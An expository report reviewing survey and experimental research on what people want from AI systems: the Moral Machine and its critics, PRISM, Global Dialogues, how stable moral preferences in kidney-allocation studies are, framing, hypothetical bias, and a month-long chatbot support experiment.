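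The effect is an average over both the other features and the respondents. The 25 points combine an effect of 20 points among fast agents (75% − 55%) with one of 30 points among slow agents. Averaging over respondents can mislead badly. Suppose 60 respondents out of 100 always choose the faster agent and, if the speeds are equal, the one that asks. The other 40 refuse any agent that asks whenever the pair offers one that doesn't. The effect of asking is +25 points for the first group and −50 for the second, so the overall effect is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points. A developer would read this as a slight public dislike of being asked, although 60% of people prefer an agent that asks when everything else is equal. Perhaps a minority that cares intensely should outweigh a majority that cares mildly, but a developer can't tell from the single figure that this has happened.

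### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this type was about self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, showed visitors a car that could not avoid killing somebody and asked what the car should do. For example, it could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

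The site presented the dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was completely random, and the other 12 focused on six features of the potential victims: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. All 13 dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculated an average effect for each of these nine features in the way shown above.

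People had the strongest preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, which means that people spared the young about three times in four when they had to choose between the two. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers, or for leaving the car on course, were weak. Awad and colleagues found that the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters with different priorities. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in one made up largely of Latin American countries.

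With so many decisions, sampling error was very small (the standard error on the figure for age was 0.0008). But the visitors had selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies prefer. A much smaller random sample would have been less precise, but it would have answered a better question, what a country's population thinks. The number of respondents also varied widely by country, from 101 to 448,125 in the cluster analysis.

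A more serious objection is that visitors could not give some answers, such as that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They randomly assigned people from Britain and the United States to two versions of the question. In one, respondents had to choose which group the car should save, and 87.7% chose women over men. In the other, they could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. A developer who had run only the first version would have concluded that the public wanted cars to discriminate by sex.

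In a published reply, Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They argue that the third could just as accurately have offered a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated some of this criticism. In a second study, they reworded the third option so that the car decided whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted it to ignore sex. But support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

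The reply also reports results from a third way of asking, in which 585,531 visitors moved sliders after their 13 decisions to show how much each feature should count. The middle of a slider meant equal treatment. Visitors chose the middle most often for sex and fitness. They also chose it for social status, although their earlier choices had favoured people of higher status. For age they still leaned towards the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, so this test was not neutral either. Someone who had just saved several children had to drag the slider away from children to say that age should not matter.

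So a developer could fairly safely conclude that people want cars to save more lives and do not want them to take account of sex or status. People's answers about age depend on the method. Awad and colleagues say that the methods may be measuring one stable set of preferences in different ways, or that people may have fragmented preferences that have "yet to be solidified". The second explanation is close to Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they answer. Neither team can tell which explanation is right, because neither asked the same people to think about the conflict between their answers.

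### From a description to a rule

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive. Other work soon used its data to suggest how a car could make decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains the procedure, which Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. From people's choices, an algorithm estimates how much weight the population gives to each feature. The car then lists the features of each possible outcome as numbers x, multiplies them by the weights β, and picks the outcome with the highest total:

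score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

A clinic agent could use the same procedure. If 60% of people give "asks first" a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1, the average is +0.2, and the agent asks everybody every time. If the 40% feel twice as strongly and give it −2, the average is −0.2, and the agent asks nobody. Neither average shows that people disagreed. Reducing preferences to one number may be unavoidable for a car that has to act in a fraction of a second, but it would be foolish for a booking agent, since users can choose their own settings.

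*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* objects to an earlier step, inferring what is moral from what people prefer. The example of the husband's veto over his wife's medical appointments raised the same problem. Awad and colleagues are more careful about this step than some of those who used their data. They note that official German guidelines from 2017 prohibit cars from distinguishing between victims by age or other personal features, and they don't conclude that Germany should change the rule. But they think a government that goes against a strong public preference should be ready to explain itself when a car kills a child.

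### Answers in people's own words

When researchers supply the answer options, they also decide which issues respondents can raise, and open questions avoid this. PRISM, a dataset of people's views about language models and conversations with them, includes written instructions from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine telling an AI language model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and anything they did not want to see.

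Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of respondents. Every other value was below 25%, including a helpful or friendly manner (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Most wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned scientific processes such as peer review. A few wanted it to state unpopular truths that they thought political correctness was suppressing. On a disputed medical claim, those who wanted all sides would expect to see both, those who trusted experts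 would want the consensus, and those worried about political correctness might distrust the experts. All of them would presumably have rated "accurate and reliable" highly in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey.

Respondents also disagreed on some matters. Of the 229 who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. On restrictions and guardrails, 106 were in favour and 38 against. One respondent said that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had helped reduce their suicidal thoughts, and that they were frustrated when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A numerical rating of "safety measures" would have shown this person's low score but not the reasons for it.

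Many respondents distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Some, for example, wanted the model to avoid abusive language, or to avoid sounding human, unless the user asked otherwise. This is one of the study's most useful findings for developers, because software can follow a rule with an exception. People who only pick the better of two replies, as in much of the training of language models, can't express that exception. However, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people drew the distinction, and the question encouraged it by inviting respondents to describe how the model should adapt to different contexts.

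The percentages don't measure how many people care about each value. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as whatever was at the top of people's minds. Only 2% asked for privacy and nobody asked for democracy, but it clearly doesn't follow that the other 98% would accept a model leaking their secrets. Likewise, the 51% who did not mention truthfulness were not rejecting it, and may have taken it for granted.

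The figures also depend on who codes the answers. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the two coders agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed most over what counted as friendliness or customisation, so a gap of a few points between such categories means little. The difference between 49% for truthfulness and 23% for the next value is probably too large to come from the coding.

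Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 of the conversations PRISM participants had with language models. Twelve of the replies they checked made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the participant preferred the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, and the participants probably didn't notice the errors. But it shows how training a model only on such choices could lead a developer away from the value people mentioned most often when asked.

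### Global Dialogues on AI agents

The Collective Intelligence Project's survey series, Global Dialogues, asks about a new topic every other month. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the sixth round, on agents, around eight in ten people preferred an agent that asks before acting, even if this made it slower. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the organisers designed this round partly to find out which trade-offs people would accept.

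A question that includes a drawback is better than one that asks only for a rating, but "slower" is a vague drawback. Eight in ten people might accept a delay of a minute, and far fewer a delay that loses them the appointment. The conjoint method could find how long a delay people would accept by varying its length at random.

The same round asked what should happen when things go wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project says that nearly everyone expects human backup, but the figures it gives are only for people who use AI every day at work, who may well know more about AI's errors than others do. Of these users, 94% wanted a person to step in when AI makes an error, and three quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important.

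These results suggest a rule under which agents ask less often before making bookings that a user can reverse, instead of always asking. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly interprets the answers as willingness to use agents as long as people can recover from errors. A further question would be needed to find out whether the people who wanted refunds would accept fewer prompts in return.

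The series also shows the limits of sampling across regions. Prolific, which recruits the participants, stratifies them by sex and country in regions where it has many people registered. Where people are harder to reach, anyone in the region can take part until the places are filled. This brings in answers from places that most surveys ignore, but a region's responses may come mainly from a few countries with many willing participants. Small regional samples also limit precision. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents live in one region and half of them agree with a statement, the margin of error for that region is about 7 percentage points either way, even with perfectly random sampling.

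### Asking how to settle the values instead

People who disagree about how an AI system should behave might still agree on a way to decide. Researchers asked about this in two online surveys, each of about 1,000 people in the United States.

In the first, respondents gave their views on eight contentious issues, such as abortion, border controls and eating meat, and then judged seven ways for society to settle moral disagreements. These included democracy, debate among well-meaning experts, thinking about the issue for a very long time, and going along with friends and family. On average, respondents approved of all seven. The researchers then asked them to imagine a future society of wise, educated and well-intentioned people in which the procedure led to the opposite of their own view on abortion. Approval fell but stayed positive for every procedure except going along with friends and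 family.

The second survey, which the team ran before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, was about AI. It described three very capable systems (a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee) and asked where their instructions should come from. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Letting users decide was popular for the assistant but not for the government adviser, presumably because the adviser's decisions would affect everyone else. The most popular option was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed best for society.

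Most users never attend a deliberative forum, and these answers, if sincere, help with that problem. People who accept a procedure in advance, even when it goes against them, have given the developer some reason to apply its results to them. But the surveys described ideal procedures, and a weekend forum with a briefing document falls far short of a society in which everybody is better educated than today's professors. The option about outcomes also had a built-in advantage, because it is hard to vote against the best result for society, and respondents did not have to say who would check that the AI had found it. Most respondents to the first survey also expected each procedure to come out slightly closer to their own opinion than to the opposite one, which makes it easier to defer to.

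In trial runs for the second survey, the researchers checked whether people understood the description of the AI by asking for examples of what it could and could not do. The examples showed that participants had misunderstood the first four versions, and the researchers kept rewriting the description until the fifth version worked. Without that check, people would have answered just as readily, and the results would have looked just as clear despite the misunderstanding.

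### Asking for a reason with each choice

The reasons people give for their survey answers can reveal misunderstandings and show what they wanted their choices to achieve. In *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) developed a method for surveys in which people choose between policies and explain each choice in writing. The method is meant to work out how each respondent ranks a set of values. They tested it on a large existing survey about the move to new sources of energy.

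The method estimates the ranking once from the person's choices and again from her reasons, and the reasons take priority if the two estimates conflict. This priority rests on the philosophical claim that if someone chose by weighing her values, those values will appear in the reason she gives. In the clinic example, someone might choose the agent that pays without asking, but write that she hates the thought of software spending her money. A program using only her choice would rank convenience above control, whereas Liscio and colleagues' method would rank control first.

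Liscio and colleagues tested the method by comparing its rankings with the judgements of human evaluators. Estimates from reasons alone matched those judgements visibly better than estimates from choices alone, and estimates from both matched slightly better still. They also designed a way for a program to follow up with people whose choices and reasons conflict. They tested it only on answers already in the survey, and it brought no substantial improvement over similar strategies.

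One weakness of the test is that the evaluators were judging other people. Their agreement shows that the method interprets an answer much as a human reader would, but not that it gets the respondent's values right. The woman at the clinic may have meant her choice and written the reason carelessly, or she may have written what sounded respectable, since professing a value takes little effort. The obvious way to find out is to show her the conflict and ask which answer she stands by. That is fairer than a fixed priority, and the follow-up that Liscio and colleagues propose is a step towards it.

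People who write down their reasons in a survey also put what they want into words, without needing an audience. Developers could get much of the benefit of deliberation by adding a text box to a questionnaire, but only if most of that benefit comes from finding the words rather than from hearing a good objection.

### How far a single answer goes

Surveys give developers a lot of information for little money. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch paid each American respondent £0.75 for about five minutes, so the 1,800 people they recruited cost £1,350 before the survey company's fees. Samples of that size can show a difference of half a point between women and men, or of nearly a point between two countries, and leave little doubt that the difference exists in the panels the respondents came from. A forum of a few hundred people can't make these comparisons as well. A survey is therefore the right first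 step for anyone who suspects that a rule suits the young but harms the old, or suits one country but offends another.

But a precise result can be mistaken for a stable public opinion. If 1,756 people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, about 50% would say yes, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, and a second survey would produce nearly the same figure. Differences between groups, such as women and men, are better evidence that respondents weren't answering at random, because random answers would split about the same way in every group. Awad and colleagues make a similar argument about the Moral Machine, where countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to American ones. Even so, a question can push a whole population in one direction. For example, 87.7% of respondents saved the women when the only alternative was to save the men.

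Each of these surveys reports people's views at one point in time, so none shows whether a particular person would give the same answer a month later. They also don't show what people would say after hearing the best case against their view. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend that future studies tell respondents about the trade-offs involved. One of their examples comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), who trained language models to be warmer and found that the models became less accurate. Some survey respondents asked for a friendly model, some for a truthful one, and some for both, but they had no reason to think these qualities could conflict.

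Experience could also change people's answers. The Moral Machine recorded what people thought about hypothetical deaths, and Awad and colleagues thought preferences might well shift once cars had killed identifiable victims. The same could happen on a smaller scale once an AI agent has booked someone into the wrong clinic and lost their deposit.

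## Do survey answers last, and do they match real choices?

A developer who turns a survey result into a rule assumes that respondents would give the same answer next month and would choose the same way if the choice were real. Researchers can test the first assumption by asking the same people the same question several times. The second is harder to test because they have to set up a situation in which the choice has consequences.

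### The same patients, session after session

There are fewer donor kidneys than patients who need one, so someone has to decide who goes first. Some researchers want AI tools to help decide, and propose using surveys to learn which patients people think should have priority. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's answers are stable enough to be used this way.

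They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session showed 60 pairs of invented patients, and participants chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney. In the second study, the patients differed in weight, years of life they would gain, time spent waiting, number of elderly dependants, and hours a week they could work afterwards. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the left and right patients and shuffled the order of the features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

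Three of the six pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had an elderly dependent and could work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, had no dependents and could not work. Almost everybody chose the first patient every time. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years, had a dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, could work twice as many hours, had no dependents and had waited three years. People chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

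For each person and each repeated pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = times the person chose the patient they chose more often / times they saw the pair

Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses one of them eight times has a stability of 80%. Response instability is the remainder, here 20%.

Average stability on the easy pairs was about 99%. Boerstler and colleagues report average instability of around 10–18% on controversial pairs, although the averages were 10% to 14% for the four pairs that actually divided participants. People varied widely, and some split their choices evenly between the two patients. Only five of the 52 people analysed in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

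Carelessness explains little of this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. But the samples were small. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who gave at least half of the answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second, and people who keep answering questions about kidneys for two weeks may be more consistent than those who drop out.

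Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with far more people. It had five sessions, about two days apart. 1,410 people took part, and the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. The patients now had eight features, including past violent crimes and how much they drank before they fell ill. Each of the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs, and was lowest where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

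Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar range, 8–20%, from earlier research on whether it is right to sacrifice some people to save others. If somebody goes against their usual answer only 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will still differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The formula also gives fairly high stability scores to people with no view. Somebody who tossed a coin for each of six showings would have an average stability of 66%, because they would usually pick one patient more often than the other.

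### Close calls

People mostly change their answers when the two patients seem about equally deserving to them. To show this, both teams used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight β they gave to each feature F, and then measured how close a repeated pair was for that person:

difficulty = −| Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F) |

A difficulty of zero means that the two patients score equally, and a large negative number means that one scores much higher. Suppose someone gives one point for each year of life gained and five for each year of waiting. On these two features alone, the patients in the divisive pair tie, with 10 + 25 = 35 points for the first and 20 + 15 = 35 for the second. Someone who also gives one point for each year of life gained but only two for each year of waiting would score them 20 and 26, which favors the second patient. The person whose scores tie is more likely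 to change answers from one session to the next. In the larger study, people who considered more features were also less stable.

People's answers are least reliable on the pairs where they find it hard to choose. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train an AI system on the answers, because those pairs reveal the most about how someone weighs a year of life against a year of waiting. An easy pair reveals little, because almost any weights lead to the same choice.

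Boerstler and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation, that some participants were indifferent between patients they saw as nearly equal. A person who doesn't mind which of two patients gets the kidney can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without being inconsistent. The researchers point out that the choice still matters to the patients. A tool for allocating kidneys should probably treat such a case as a tie and settle it by some fair procedure, rather than by whichever patient the respondent happened to pick.

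### Changes in how people decide

A person can answer the six repeated pairs consistently and still start to judge other patients differently. Keswani and colleagues therefore built a separate statistical model from each person's answers in each session, and had the models predict choices on 10,000 random pairs. They measured how far two sessions' models agreed, beyond what chance would produce:

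model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Some disagreement between sessions would appear even if people never changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine exactly how somebody decides. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating respondents who always applied the same strict rules. In their second study, models from different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed on 88.6% of pairs. For real people the figure was 79.6%, only about six points higher than the 73.4% agreement between models of two different people.

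Keswani and colleagues then split their participants into four groups at the median of both measures. The largest groups were the 147 people who were stable on both and the 153 who were unstable on both. The AI models that the researchers trained to predict people's choices had a higher error rate for the unstable group. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points, for a small language model trained on everybody's answers together, to 16 points, for models trained on one person at a time. However, the small language model made more errors for every group.

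Part of the extra error is unavoidable. If somebody departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. But in three of four tests, models also became less accurate over time for the people who were unstable on both measures, even though less than two weeks had passed since the session on which the researchers had trained them.

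### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients ten times. One chooses A, A, A, A, A, A, A, B, B, B and the other A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, A, B. Both have a stability of 70%, because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the choices. But the first person seems to have changed her mind after the seventh showing, while the second seems never to have been sure.

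If the first person has changed her mind for good reasons, an AI tool should follow her later answers, but if the second is wavering at random, it should average all ten answers equally. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) use simulations to separate three possibilities. A person's weights can stay fixed while her answers vary in close cases, her weights themselves can vary at random, or she can adopt new weights and keep them. Choosing each new question based on earlier answers usually reduces the number of questions needed. When the simulated people made drastic changes and there were many features to consider, this method did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, because it relied on outdated answers.

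Keswani and colleagues looked for trends across real participants' sessions, including in how many features each person relied on, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. The people whose repeated answers were stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way, which suggests that their answers changed because of noise in close cases. People whose answers and models were both unstable kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. They also answered faster than the group of 55, so some may have judged each pair afresh.

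These patterns narrow down the explanations, but more than one remains. A participant who ends up deciding by years of life alone may have worked out over the course of 200 cases that this is what she cares about, or she may have been tired of reading eight lines about every patient. Entropy would fall in the same way in both cases. Keswani and colleagues think an AI tool should follow the change in the first case and could ignore it in the second, and they accept that no one can tell from choices alone which it was.

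Interviews can help because the interviewer can ask people why they revise their views. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, the same group of researchers (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney patients. They report that four changed their opinions during the conversation and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements. This fits the claim that people alter what they want as they put it into words, but twenty interviews can show only that this happens, not how often, and the interviewer's presence may also affect what people say.

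### What switching does to a majority

A developer who needs one rule for everybody may not care which people change their answers, as long as the overall percentage is right. Whether it is right depends on who switches. Suppose 60 out of 100 people truly want an AI agent to get approval before it pays a clinic's fee, and 40 do not.

| What happens in the survey | Supporters who say yes | Opponents who say yes | Result |
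|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 15% of each side switch at random | 51 | 6 | 57% |
| 25% of supporters and 5% of opponents switch | 45 | 2 | 47% |
| The wording moves 20% of supporters and no opponents | 48 | 0 | 48% |

When both sides switch at the same rate, the result moves towards 50% but can't cross it. With a switching rate e and a true share s,

observed share = s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) × e

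A researcher who knows the switching rate e can calculate the true share from the observed one. With 15% switching, an observed 57% means a true share of (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 60%. In a large sample, such random switching makes a majority look smaller than it is, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

The figure of 15% is realistic. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked a broad sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, lifespan, work and much else. When about 2,000 participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, 74% made the same choice. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random about 30% of the time. Half of those answers would match the person's real preference by chance, so about 15% of all answers went against it. The researchers calculate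 that on an average pair, 80% of people truly preferred one life and 20% the other, while the survey showed 71% and 29%.

Their model assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy and that nobody's real preference changed during the four weeks. The first assumption is doubtful, given how much participants in the kidney studies varied. It matters most when one side's answers are noisier than the other's, as in the third row of the table. There, a majority with a mild preference loses to a minority with a firm one, even though the question isn't badly worded. This could easily happen with approval prompts. Many people might mildly favour them, while a smaller group that has already used an agent firmly opposes them.

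Boerstler and colleagues warn that unstable answers make it hard to be certain about the pair in which the first patient got 52.9% of the choices. If people on both sides switched equally often, the formula above would give a true share of about 54%. Stronger reasons for doubt are that only 52 people answered and that those who favoured one patient may have switched more often than those who favoured the other.

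Asking the same question several times reduces the noise. If someone answers against her real view 15% of the time, the majority of three separate answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. In the example, a survey that asked everyone three times and counted each person's majority answer would show nearly 59%. Repetition would not help with the last row of the table, because a slanted question is slanted every time it is asked.

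### No opinion, or a bad question?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) studied a panel of American voters who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that their answers in one wave were only weakly related to their answers in the next. He concluded that large parts of the public "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. On this view, many people answer only because an interviewer has asked, and adding up their answers doesn't show what the public wants.

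Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers mainly to the survey questions. He estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer categories would produce by themselves. His estimates accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Respondents could have had settled attitudes that the survey measured badly.

Suppose, in the clinic example, that someone firmly believes an agent should ask before it spends more than forty dollars, and she is asked in a survey whether agents should get approval for "significant" payments. In March she thinks of a twenty-dollar fee and says no, and in June she thinks of a two-hundred-dollar scan and says yes. Her view has not changed, and she would have given the same answer both times if the question had named the amount.

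If Achen is right, developers should ask more precise questions and combine several of them, but if Converse is right, precision won't help people who have no view, and developers should identify those people before counting their answers. Participants in the kidney studies saw the exact number of years and hours for each patient and still changed their answers, so vague wording can't explain much of the instability. But the same people were about 99% stable on the easy pairs, so they must have had some views about who should get a kidney. Their values seem to have been clear enough to settle the easy cases but not the close ones.

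Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind. This is close to the idea that people construct preferences as they respond. They also point out that two waves of a survey are not enough to tell lasting changes of opinion from random ones.

A third survey wave makes it possible to distinguish random variation in answers from lasting changes of mind. Suppose 85% of people give the same answer in March and June. If the rest answered at random around a fixed opinion, about 85% will also give the same answer in March and September, because random variation doesn't build up over time. If instead 15% change their minds for good in each period, agreement between March and September will fall to about 75%. Zaller and Feldman report strong evidence from panels with three and five waves that almost all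 the instability is random. Most of the questions in those panels were about politics in general, however, and people may well change their minds for good more often about AI agents, which are new to them and keep changing.

### Wording and order

Framing effects occur when people judge the same facts differently depending on how the facts are described. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested how hard these effects are to avoid. They gave moral problems to professional philosophers and other academics. One was a choice of programmes against a deadly disease, described either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. The others were trolley problems, in which somebody can save several people by causing the death of one, and these were presented in different orders.

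Both the description and the order changed people's judgements, and the philosophers were just as susceptible as the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or who considered themselves experts on it.

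This finding is more troubling for developers than random switching, because framing pushes people in one direction. A questionnaire that calls the approval step "protection against unwanted charges" could produce the reverse of the table's fourth row, with opponents becoming supporters. Developers can address this by assigning different wordings and orders to respondents at random and comparing the results. This won't show which wording is right, but the choice hardly matters if support stays above 60% under all of them.

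Economists have run into a related problem since the 1980s in surveys that put a price on things such as wildlife. According to a blog post from the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, this research found that people's answers change too much when a superficial detail of the question changes, and too little when the substance does. The post warns that the ratings people give to AI output, which developers use for training, could misrepresent their preferences in the same way. To check for the second problem in the clinic question, a developer could give different respondents different fees. If as many people want approval for a payment of two dollars as for one of two thousand, they are probably reacting to the general idea of software spending money, and a developer shouldn't use their answers to set a limit.

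### When the choice is real

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. Environmental economists have studied it most, because they often need to estimate the value of things people have never had to pay for, such as a forest or a clean river. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that each used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what people actually paid. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. A few comparisons showed far larger gaps, which may explain why many economists had believed that people typically overstate by a factor of two or three.

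Researchers have tried several ways to reduce hypothetical bias. Some explain the bias to respondents before they answer and ask them to guard against it. Others ask people who said yes how sure they are, and count only those who are very sure. Still others try to convince respondents that their answers will influence a real decision. Murphy and colleagues found some evidence that such corrections work, but their results depended heavily on the statistical model they used. They also found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount, which is a reason to ask people to choose between two described agents.

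These remedies transfer only partly to questions about AI behaviour. Telling respondents that a developer will use their answers is easy, provided that it's true. Counting only people who are very sure works for purchases, where researchers can check the corrected results against real payments. A moral survey may have nothing to check them against, and this correction would exclude people who find the case difficult, some of whom have probably thought about it most.

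In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared what people said they would do in a moral dilemma with what people did when they believed it was real. Participants stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They were told that the five mice would soon get a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. There was no shock, but participants didn't know that. 16% didn't press the button, while 34% of a separate group who only read about the situation said they wouldn't press it. Participants' answers to the usual written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several also didn't predict what they did with the mice.

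Most people in both groups favoured pressing the button, but the hypothetical answers misjudged the size of that majority. The failure to predict individuals is a more serious problem for an AI system meant to learn one user's morals from written cases. However, the decision affected mice rather than people, and it took place in a laboratory, where participants may have trusted that nothing terrible could happen. The experiment shows that hypothetical answers can differ from real choices, but not how much they differ in surveys about clinics or cars.

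In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people's moral views about self-driving cars differed from their own buying preferences. In one of their six online studies, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but for themselves they preferred a car that always protects its passengers. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to sacrifice them.

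Both answers in these studies were stated preferences, one about everybody's cars and the other about one's own. Nobody bought a car, so the results don't prove that people don't mean what they say about morality. A person can sincerely hold both preferences, just as someone can favour a tax and still take every deduction she's entitled to. Sales figures would be the wrong guide for a developer writing a rule for all cars, since they would show what each buyer wants for herself while other people bear the risk. But the developer can't ignore what people want for their own cars either, because, as Bonnefon and colleagues warn, a rule that keeps people from buying safer cars could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

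Real choices can also be misleading evidence of what people value. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of economists who try to infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. The people who take such jobs are unusual, the jobs differ from safer ones in other ways, and few people are good at judging small changes in the risk of death. Some people also believe that life is priceless but don't wear seat belts. Approving an agent's action with a half-second click is a real choice too, but that alone is a poor reason to prefer it to a careful answer.

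### After a month of conversations

Experience can also change what people say they want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after, participants answered separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human for talking about personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

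| Daily conversations | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the group that had personal conversations and fell by 1.2 points in the group that had impersonal ones, a difference of 12.8 points.

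The groups were not equal at the start, despite the random assignment. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for participants' first answers, the odds of preferring AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal one. They had also enrolled 2,539 people but analysed fewer than half, because many dropped out, skipped conversations or missed surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot had more reason to leave the personal group. Finally, Shi and colleagues asked participants what they would choose, but did not measure whether they confided less in friends.

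The obvious argument for developers to follow people's last-day answers rather than their first-day ones is that people had learned something by then. In two shorter experiments by the same team, participants talked for five minutes about an emotional experience, either with an AI or with another person. Those who talked to an AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. After the conversation, even those who had asked for a human rated the AI as highly for support as those who had asked for an AI had rated it beforehand. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI would choose one over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. On the first day of the month-long experiment, many participants were presumably guessing what such conversations would be like.

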